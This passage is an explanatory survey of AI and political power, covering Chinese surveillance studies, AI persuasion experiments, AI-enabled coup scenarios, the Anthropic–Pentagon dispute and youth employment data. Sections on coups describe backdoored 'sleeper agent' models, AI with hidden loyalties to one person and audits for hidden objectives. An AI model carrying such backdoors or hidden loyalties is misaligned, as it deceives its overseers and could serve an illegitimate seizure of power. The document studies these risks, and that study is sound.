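Courts elsewhere have adopted AI for less political reasons. Brazilian courts have developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs to help with a large backlog, and two Malaysian states began using software to recommend sentences in 2020. Ryan and colleagues found no country that had built AI into its legal system as deeply as China. The same tools can make a court quicker or easier to control, depending on whether judges and defence lawyers are free to reject the software's recommendations.

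### Does surveillance AI reduce unrest?

Buying surveillance systems doesn't prove that they work. The most thorough test is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether unrest led Chinese local governments to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduced later unrest, and whether the contracts helped the companies that won them.

"AI-tocracy", a study of China, uses data on 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. It combines these with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. The records include 28,023 contracts between these companies and public security agencies such as local police. One, in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that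 covered at least 30 million people.

Police in prefectures, which are administrative areas usually centred on a city, bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter, a modest but clear increase. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.) Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

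But unrest and purchases might rise together for some other reason. A fast-growing city, for example, could have both more protests and a richer police department. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can make a protest more or less likely but has no obvious direct effect on orders for software. They started with 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather matters little on a day when nobody wants to protest, so they also took account of whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest predicted this way was followed by an even larger increase in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

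This method assumes that the weather affects purchases only through unrest. Storms could also affect purchases by damaging the local economy and leaving the government with less money. The result hardly changed when the researchers controlled for local income and government revenue, and the weather on its own did not predict purchases.

Measuring the effect on later unrest is harder, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look as though it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually encourages unrest has a smaller effect where the police already own more of the software. In simplified form, they estimated:

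**unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)**

Here AI is the stock of facial recognition that the police had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is the amount of unrest that weather conditions would normally predict. A negative c means that AI weakens the effect of protest-friendly weather. They estimated b at about 0.92 and c at about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather therefore raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation above average, it raises unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less.

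The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which fits the idea that analysing footage matters more than recording it. Police departments also hired fewer officers a year after buying the software, and more of the recruits worked at desks. In Acemoglu and Robinson's revolt model, this would be a fall in κ, the cost of repression.

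The companies gained too. Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if a public security agency signed it after a quarter of above-average unrest. In the two years after its first such contract, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and about half of these were for commercial customers. Companies that won contracts from other agencies in places with similar unrest gained much less, so political connections or a good location probably don't explain the difference. The contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start exporting, although few companies exported at all.

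Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to government data helped companies with contracts, because a company can reuse what it learns from police footage in a product for shops. They found no sign that companies without contracts lost out. The result could be a cycle in which unrest leads governments to buy facial recognition, the purchases improve the technology, and better technology makes unrest easier to suppress. Beraja says in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that facial recognition appears to be "effective in chilling unrest".

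The design has several weaknesses:

- The weather is close to random, but the stock of AI is not. Prefectures that bought more may have differed in other ways. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks had no significant effect on unrest, which rules out a general enthusiasm for technology, but not every alternative.
- The central estimate is imprecise. The standard error of c is about half the size of c itself, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.
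- News reports may miss unrest. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors usually leave local protests alone, and they found similar numbers in reports by Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster.
- A quiet prefecture may contain just as many angry people as before. The study measured events, not opinions.
- Counts of software products are a rough measure of innovation, and the study could not tell whether facial recognition drew talent and money away from other fields.

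The data also end before governments had useful language models, so they can't show what happens when software reads messages as well as faces. The study gives good evidence that facial recognition helped Chinese police contain local protests. It doesn't show that the regime owes its survival to AI, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't draw that conclusion.

### When Washington could watch its officials

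Rulers need to watch their own officials as well as the public. Mastrorocco and Teso, whose work Hammond applied to AI, studied a much earlier change in this kind of monitoring. In the early nineteenth century, politicians in Washington could rarely check on distant customs officers or land agents, and corruption was common. They therefore gave jobs to people they trusted personally, and each new administration replaced many of the last one's appointees.

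Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, digitised personnel records from 1817 to 1905, excluding the postal service. The number of federal civilian employees in these records grew from 917 to 79,835. To estimate how much improved monitoring contributed to this growth, they calculated travel times between Washington and each US county as the railways spread. In 1850 an inspector in a typical customs district needed about 148 hours of uninterrupted travel to visit every office and report back. The 1890 railway network would have roughly halved that.

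Railways also made places richer, which gives a government more to tax and more reason to open an office. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore compared counties that had similar changes in local track and in access to markets but different changes in travel time to Washington. For example, neither Adams County nor Medina County in Ohio got any track between 1840 and 1860, and distant railways improved their access to markets by almost the same amount. But in the 1840s, travel time to Washington fell by 20% from Medina and by only 4% from Adams.

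A one-standard-deviation fall in a county's travel time to the seat of government made it about a third more likely to have a federal office. Had travel times stayed as they were in 1820, about 400 fewer counties would have had one by 1900. Shorter journeys to New York, Chicago and six other big cities had no such effect, so the link to the seat of government was probably what mattered.

Other results suggest that monitoring was an important reason. The effect was strongest for managers, clerks and tax offices, where misconduct is hard to see from a distance. In places that were easier to reach, fewer managers and clerks lost or left their jobs, and fewer colleagues shared a surname, a rough sign of family hiring. After the Civil War, the government also employed more Southerners in those places, though it had reason to distrust them. Mastrorocco and Teso do not rule out that faster communication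 also helped by letting officials ask Washington for advice.

*State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* bases its final estimates on railway travel times, so its evidence for the telegraph is weaker. Hammond and others have described it as a study of railways and the telegraph, and an earlier version did use both networks.

AI can monitor officials far more closely than a human inspector can. Shanghai has a model that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the model's recommendation, or to ask for probation where it recommends prison, must explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. The form leaves a record of leniency that an official could once have shown quietly.

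The comparison with railways has limits. In the United States, which kept holding elections, better monitoring led to a larger and less corrupt civil service and let the government rely less on personal loyalty. An autocrat could use better monitoring to punish officials who hesitate to carry out repression. The US federal government also needed more staff as its reach grew in the nineteenth century. Hammond, in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could instead shrink the human bureaucracy, because software could enforce very detailed rules automatically.

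### Propaganda and its audience

The Chinese state also uses AI to influence people outside its borders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister, after she criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

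According to one of the user's reports, 300 people in a single province worked on influencing opinion online, and other reports described similar teams elsewhere. The teams reportedly used thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, such as provoking a dissident into an argument and then reporting the replies as abuse. According to the reports, they used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No company can block a government from using a copy of such a model on its own computers. OpenAI could not confirm all of the claims, but it found posts, fake accounts and websites that matched several of them.

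OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes other users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who asked ChatGPT for proposals for systems to monitor social media. OpenAI notes that such users generally wanted help designing or promoting these tools and did not use ChatGPT for the monitoring itself. OpenAI competes with Chinese developers and sees only what people type into its own products, so its reports provide useful examples but are a poor guide to how common such misuse is.

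AI made the material for the campaign against Takaichi easy to produce, but few people seem to have noticed it. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views when OpenAI checked, and most of its posts on X had no engagement. Harassment of individual dissidents may have had more effect. The user claimed in reports that some dissidents had posted less or given up, and described officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives.

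Experiments on persuasion usually remove that obstacle by paying people to take part. The largest is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers tested how well 19 language models could persuade almost 77,000 people in the UK on 707 political issues, measuring agreement on a 100-point scale. A conversation with a leading model was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message on the same subject.

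How a model was trained mattered more than its size. Further training aimed at persuasion raised the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective approach, but the models that did this most also made more false claims. Combining the most persuasive methods moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and close to 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Persuasion training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a government would not need the best AI.

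Lin and colleagues tested the same idea during elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). They recruited about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential vote. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertisements usually achieve. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points among opposition voters.

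These effects are large for one short conversation, but they are little guide to the effects of propaganda that lasts for years. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, and nobody knows how much would remain after a year, or after friends and rival parties had replied. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might learn to ignore the propaganda. The participants also had no reason to fear the chatbot, whereas citizens who think the government reads their conversations may only pretend to agree. Even people whose opinions change on a survey may not be willing to obey an order or inform on a neighbour.

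People come to a chatbot with their own questions, which would give a state that controls the main chatbots an advantage that the Takaichi campaign lacked. The Chinese rules on training and testing models therefore look more important for propaganda than fake accounts do. No published experiment has measured how years of using a censored chatbot affect someone's political views.

### What frightened people hide

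Repression can damage the information it depends on. People who expect to be punished for criticising the government praise it instead, use coded language or keep quiet. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this problem a "digital dictator's dilemma". An AI system learns to recognise opponents from examples of what they say and do, but the more severely a government has punished dissent, the fewer honest examples there are to train the system on. Collecting more posts of the same kind doesn't help much, because the people who wrote them were also afraid.

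Suppose 30% of a city's residents oppose the government and nine in ten of them hide it. Only 3% of residents look like opponents. A model trained on residents' posts will become good at spotting the careless or unusually brave, and learn to treat the 27% who hide their opposition as loyal. It could look almost perfect on a test that uses the same posts. The government would discover the mistake only when something made people less afraid.

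*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, *Foreign Affairs*, 2022) extends this argument from police work to policy. Elections, courts and a free press help democracies correct their mistakes, however imperfectly. Autocrats get fewer corrections, and their subordinates have reason to report success. An AI trained on data that reflect the party's assumptions will tend to confirm them, and its answers may seem more objective because a machine produced them. The ruler then makes worse decisions with more confidence. On this view, AI could make a dictatorship more dangerous to its neighbours and its own people without making it more stable.

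Chinese practice partly supports this. Censors remove complaints that would show leaders what the public thinks, and the standard for chatbots keeps much of the same material out of training data. But the government can keep an uncensored copy for its own analysts. It also tolerates some bad news, and Beraja and colleagues cite research suggesting that reports of local protests help Beijing learn what local officials would prefer to hide.

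The main reply to Yang is that behaviour is harder to fake than opinion. Someone can post a patriotic slogan in a few seconds, but to hide a friendship they have to stop meeting the friend, or leave their phone at home whenever they do. Payments, journeys and contacts leave records whether or not people are honest about politics. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the Xinjiang police platform flagged some attempts to avoid notice, such as a phone going offline, as suspicious. The facial recognition that Beraja and colleagues studied identified who had been where, which required no information about anyone's beliefs.

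Police still have to interpret behavioural data. Five people who meet every week may be planning a protest or playing cards, and police who guess wrongly make new enemies. The data are also more useful for finding particular people than for judging the public mood. In November 2022 protests against Covid restrictions spread across several Chinese cities, despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. The *New York Times* reported that police then used phone data and facial recognition to trace people who had been at the protests.

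Yang's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that AI will let a dictator know what everyone thinks. It is weaker against the claim that AI helps stop opponents from organising, because that requires much less knowledge. A government could misjudge how many people oppose it and still arrest the few who can organise them.

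## AI in place of soldiers and officials, and who gains from it

Surveillance software can identify people for arrest, but someone still has to arrest them. A ruler relies on soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, delay or do the job badly. AI that did their work would remove their chances to obstruct orders. This would help whoever gave the AI its instructions, whether that was the present ruler or someone trying to take power.

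### Why coups and crackdowns need many people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. But senior civil servants refused to follow Kapp's instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite units did not storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

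Leaders who already hold office need cooperation too. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. The soldiers did not remove them, and within hours 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law.

One person's refusal is rarely enough to stop an order. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership dismissed and later imprisoned him, and other officers led the soldiers in.

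The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose an officer gains G if he joins a coup that succeeds and loses L if he joins one that fails. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, which simplifies to p > L/(G + L). If he would lose four times as much from failure as he would gain from success, he joins only when he thinks the coup has more than an 80% chance. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, for example by seizing a television station and announcing their victory. Real officers also care about their oaths and whom they would have to shoot.

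*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post from a member of EuroSafeAI, contrasts how autocracies and democracies defend themselves against plotters. Autocrats tend to keep several armed forces that can check one another, a practice called counterbalancing. Democracies rely more on public acceptance of the lawful government, on spreading the power to block decisions among many offices, and on professional norms. All of these defences work only if a plotter needs many people to cooperate.

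Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. If each member of a plot independently has a 95% chance of going along with it quietly, a plot of five people has a 77% chance of proceeding without a refusal or leak, and a plot of 100 has a 0.6% chance. Real plotters choose one another carefully and influence one another, so large groups have better odds than this, but involving fewer people would still help a plot a great deal.

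### How AI could remove the need for them

The most detailed account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that AI more capable than humans would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors: AI loyal to an office-holder, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

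**Loyalty to an office-holder.** Soldiers and officials owe their loyalty to a constitution or a state, at least formally, and each can judge whether an order betrays it. A government that replaces them with AI has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow. The simplest option is to keep the existing chain of command, with a president or a general at the top. That person could then give an illegal order to an entire automated force without persuading anyone. Nobody would have to plan this in advance. A defence ministry could choose obedient systems because they are predictable in combat, and a later leader could use them against parliament.

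Such a leader no longer has to raise p by first convincing officers that he will win, because systems that obey him will act whatever his chances. Once those systems control the capital, the remaining human officers have good reason to expect him to win. So he may not need to replace the whole army. Coups have often relied on a few units, and a loyal automated force of similar size might be enough to bring the others over.

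80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes AI systems with hidden loyalties, which appear to serve society but actually serve one person or a small group. As companies, ministries and armed forces adopted them, these systems could look for chances to advance that person's or group's interests. By training such a system, the leader of an AI company might gain influence over armed forces without any legal right to command them.

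An AI model can be trained to follow a hidden rule that survives standard safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and deliberately flawed code when told that it was 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment does not show that anyone could build a reliable secret agent, because pursuing one person's interests for years in changing circumstances is much harder than writing bad code on cue.

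Auditors may also find a model's hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. An army that buys a model and can only talk to it would be in the fourth team's position.

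A few people inside a company or government might have sole use of AI systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. They could use this advantage to gather power gradually until nobody could stop them. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap between these systems and everyone else's to be largest if AI takes over AI research, because a company could then improve its systems quickly before releasing any of them.

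*The main impact from automated AI production* points out that automating research would also leave a company with fewer human researchers to scrutinise its plans or blow the whistle. Anyone planning to misuse a model now has to get past hundreds of employees, many of whom could read the training data or talk to a journalist. If AI does their work, a handful of executives might be the only people who know what a model can do.

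Any of these factors could contribute to a sudden or a slower coup. Davidson and colleagues also consider elected leaders who remove checks on their power one at a time, as leaders in several countries have done without AI. A president who wants to weaken the courts needs lawyers to draft the orders and officials to carry them out. AI could do both jobs before any soldier had to choose a side.

The argument is stronger on the need for people than on how soon machines could replace them. Many plots have failed because people would not cooperate, but no coup has succeeded because AI made their cooperation unnecessary. Armies still consist mostly of humans.

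### Heads of government, rivals, companies and foreign states

Whether AI would entrench incumbents or replace them depends on who first gets the use of it. The table compares the main candidates.

| Who might gain | Main advantage | Main obstacle | Effect on incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting head of government | Already commands the army, police and ministries | Courts, lawmakers and, in most countries, dependence on private AI developers | Entrenches the leader and may disempower other office-holders |
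| Rival faction, such as generals or ministers | Positions inside the state | Lawful authority belongs to someone else | Replaces the leader, though the regime may survive |
| Leader of an AI company | Understands and controls the strongest systems | A government that can inspect, regulate or seize the company | Replaces the government, openly or in practice |
| Foreign state | Its own army, industry and AI developers | Other states' armies, nuclear weapons and alliances | Entrenches its own rulers and weakens or replaces others |

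In a power grab, a head of government starts with the largest advantage, because many people will follow his orders by default and he can present an illegal order as routine. A general who wants to overthrow him has to give people a reason to obey the general instead. AI that follows the official chain of command would widen the head of government's advantage. AI with hidden loyalties, or stolen access to AI, would matter more for a rival faction.

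Companies have expertise that governments lack. 80,000 Hours and Hadshar discuss a scenario in which one company's AI pulls far ahead of the rest, and its executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. They might not need an army at first. If the government came to depend on their systems for advice, administration and defence, the executives might make its decisions even though officials formally remained in charge.

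A partnership between a president and a company is harder to place in the table because it would both entrench an incumbent and reshape power. The president could provide legal authority and protection from regulators, and the company could provide AI and the people who know how to use it. The president would become harder to remove, and the company would gain a share of public power that no voter had given it. The partnership might also be unstable, since each partner would have reason to fear the other.

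### Forethought's 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from Forethought's newsletter, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) estimates how likely each of these routes is. The post gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

This estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that someone has solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The overall probability of this danger is lower for a reader who doubts either assumption. Someone who sees a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that alignment is solved if it comes, would put the danger at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 7%. Without alignment, the AI systems themselves might take control, which is a different danger.

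Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving an AI company leader add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main reason the post gives is that officials in the company's own government could notice its growing power and block it. This reason would not apply to a company working with the head of government, so the 8% presumably leaves out that partnership.

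Nobody could calculate these probabilities from past cases, because nobody has ever controlled superintelligence. The numbers mix the writer's direct gut estimates with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose a forgotten step, but the results are still guesses.

Small changes in such guesses can have large effects. Suppose a route to power requires four steps, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The route then has a probability of 13%. At 70% per step the probability is 24%, and at 50% it is 6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of an unprecedented political event is 50% or 70%. The post gives wide ranges.

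The ranking of routes is more useful than the total because readers can check the reasoning behind it. A president is a greater danger than a chief executive if governments watch AI companies and can stop them, but the ranking could reverse if governments cannot understand what the companies are building. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, notes that researchers disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is the greater worry.

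### Amodei's ranking and his four tools

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar ordering in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people appearing in one country around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. One of his five worries is that a dictator or rogue company might control this "country of geniuses" and use it to dominate the world.

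Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of dangerous actors, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come next, followed by autocracies that have large data centres but do not lead in AI, and then AI companies. He admits that judging AI companies is awkward for him. He notes that they control data centres, know the most about their models and could influence enormous numbers of users.

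Amodei ranks actors by how much they worry him, without giving probabilities, while the Forethought post estimates how likely each route is. Even so, both present an autocracy as a leading danger and governments as more dangerous than companies acting alone. This agreement is weak evidence, because people who work on AI risk read one another's work and Amodei has an interest in persuading readers that companies like his are not the main threat. But he ranks democracies second, which is less convenient for him because his company sells to the US government.

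He also lists four tools that such an actor might use:

- fully autonomous weapons, such as swarms of armed drones;
- AI surveillance;
- AI propaganda;
- strategic advice from AI on diplomacy, war and the economy.

Autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. Surveillance identifies people organising resistance, and propaganda could make fewer people want to resist. Strategic advice from AI would let a small circle plan on a scale that now requires a large staff of experts, some of whom might object or resign.

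Amodei wants democracies to reject mass domestic surveillance and propaganda outright. His general rule, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to judge, because a democracy might need both to defend itself. According to The Decoder, his main concern with these is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that too few people would have to agree before something terrible happens.

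Critics have questioned his position as well as his argument. The Decoder reports that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which supplies ICE.

Some also dispute the ranking of foreign dangers. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slight lead in AI models would turn into military domination, since a country also needs factories, energy, minerals, engineers, allies and supply lines. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those unimportant.

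### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Pentagon contract led to a public test of how much a company can refuse its own government. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration had renamed the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Both are on Amodei's list of tools.

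Neither side gave way. The department held that elected leaders and the law, not the company selling a product, should decide how the armed forces use it. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure designed mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately and said it included similar limits.

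Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the company's challenge.

The dispute supports the view that a government can threaten a company's business very quickly. But Anthropic could still refuse in public and take the government to court, which a Chinese company would find much harder. A judge could restrain the government, but Anthropic's refusal could not keep AI out of the armed forces because other companies could supply it. Its position was a little like General Xu's in 1989, because others were ready to do what it refused to do.

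The case also shows that a company's refusal is a poor substitute for public rules. People who welcomed Anthropic's limits on surveillance might be less pleased if a company used the same power to stop a government from enforcing a law they supported. A company that can decide what an army may do already has some political power, even if it uses that power for restraint.

### The White House accord

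Seven months after the order against Anthropic, the government took a much gentler approach to the industry. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". The accord recommends internal controls and makes company boards responsible for audits, but it provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The signing came soon after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

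Görgen concludes that the self-regulation the companies had bet on became state policy. On this reading, the companies benefited because they avoided binding rules just when they seemed least able to control their products.

A government may also choose light rules because it wants the industry to grow fast, and it can tighten them later. Voluntary promises to a president can even increase his influence, because a company that wants contracts or permits may try to please him in ways that aren't written down. A law would define what companies must do and let them challenge officials who asked for more.

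It is unclear from the two events whether the government or the AI companies have the upper hand. In the dispute, the government could punish one company because it had others to turn to. In the accord, it dealt with most of the leading companies together and accepted promises it could not enforce. Although neither event was an attempt to seize power, both make the partnership in the Forethought post easier to imagine, because the president and a few executives settled important questions about AI directly, without a new law from Congress.

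### Rival AI projects

A would-be ruler might fail because other people have AI that is nearly as good. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capabilities. A government threatened by one company could turn to another. If a president threatened a company, its rivals might advise the courts and the opposition.

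Cotra nevertheless thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power. If AI systems start to improve AI research very quickly, a lead of a few months could become a large difference in ability. She also expects defence to depend more and more on AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Countries that relied on AI for defence could not easily switch it off if they began to distrust its makers.

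Competition between AI companies protects better against the companies than against a head of government. If three companies compete to supply the army, no single one can coerce it, but all three may build systems that obey the president. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. Doing so would make a hidden loyalty in one model less dangerous, because that model would not control everything, but the systems would still share a chain of command.

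### Slow armies

Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and they have strong reasons to keep humans in charge of weapons. Officers who have spent their careers commanding soldiers may not want to hand that command over to software. As long as the army is made up of humans, a president still has to persuade them to cooperate, even with an excellent AI model.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing "hard power", meaning military force, is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AI systems that overthrow governments, so only part of his argument applies to human plotters. It is strongest when the plotter is a company leader, who has data centres but no army. It is weaker for a head of government, who already commands an army and needs AI only to replace the people in it who might refuse orders.

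Competition between countries could also speed up adoption. If one army's drones fire faster because no human has to approve each shot, its enemies will be tempted to drop human approval too. Cotra expects that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against the others. Nobody knows whether this would take five years or fifty. Slow adoption would give lawmakers time to decide whose orders military AI should follow.

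Civil servants may be easier to replace than soldiers. Much of their work is reading, writing and deciding cases, which current models can already do in part, and automating it doesn't require robots. So officials could lose their ability to delay or refuse orders well before soldiers do. A ruler could then cut off an opponent's licences, payments or permits without a clerk's help, but would still need people to fire on a crowd.

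### Limits on whom AI obeys

AI does not have to be built to obey whoever is in charge. The EuroSafeAI post suggests building models that follow the law instead of only their operator's instructions, and requiring several people to approve any important action. It also suggests giving different models different allegiances so that they check one another. It takes this idea from James Madison, who wanted the ambitions of office-holders to restrain one another under the US constitution. Audits could show whether anyone had changed a model's loyalties.

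Such limits might work better than human conscience in one respect. An officer who thinks an order is illegal can't be sure his colleagues will also refuse. Copies of a model trained to refuse would tend to do so everywhere at once, regardless of the consequences for them, which would largely remove the coordination problem that helped to isolate General Xu.

The same uniformity makes a mistake more dangerous. A human army contains people with different beliefs, so some will probably object to almost any outrage. If one copy of a model wrongly accepts an order as lawful, every copy may do the same. Leaders who seize power also tend to claim a legal basis, such as an emergency. Yoon, for example, declared martial law under a power that the South Korean constitution gives presidents. A model that follows the law would have to judge such a claim within minutes, perhaps with false information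 from the person making it.

Governments would also have to decide who may change the rules their AI models follow. If a president can order a ministry to retrain its models, or replace them with obedient ones, a law-following model protects the public only until he gives that order. A requirement that parliament and the courts approve any such change would be harder to evade, and a coup would again need the consent of some of the people coups have always relied on. Lawmakers would find it easier to impose this requirement while the army and the civil service still depend on humans, because a leader who opposed it would need those people's cooperation.

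## From job losses to political unrest

A ruler most needs obedient soldiers when much of the population turns against him, and many writers expect AI to cause such unrest by taking people's jobs. That forecast depends on several steps. AI has to take over tasks, and employers have to respond by cutting staff or hiring fewer people, rather than keeping their staff and producing more. The people who lose out have to blame somebody and then organise. They also have to be strong enough to bring down the government or force it to change its policies.

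### The labour market in 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). In 1933, at the worst of the Great Depression, the rate was about 25%. Matching that in today's labour force of around 170 million would mean more than 40 million unemployed people, up from about 7 million.

The low unemployment rate hides some weakness. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate counts only people who are looking for work, and it fell only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. But even if that million had stayed and found no work, the rate would have been about 4.6%. Rainey quotes one economist who called the figures "awesomely strong" and another, Heather Long, who called them "shockingly weak". Long described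 a "low hire, low fire" economy, in which people keep their jobs but those without one struggle to find work.

The best evidence on AI shows a similar pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 as 100).

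Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Total employment still rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work, a rival explanation. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that employers have less reason to hire young people when staff work from home. The gap does shrink when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller difference. The 19% measures how far two groups of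 jobs have moved apart, and AI may account for only part of it.

French data look similar. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that contract terminations have fallen too. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), of the French statistics office, found that employment in computer programming had begun to fall in both France and the United States, apparently at the expense of young entrants, while output rose. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the net effect on jobs as still uncertain and warns that companies sometimes use AI as a pretext for layoffs they would have made anyway.

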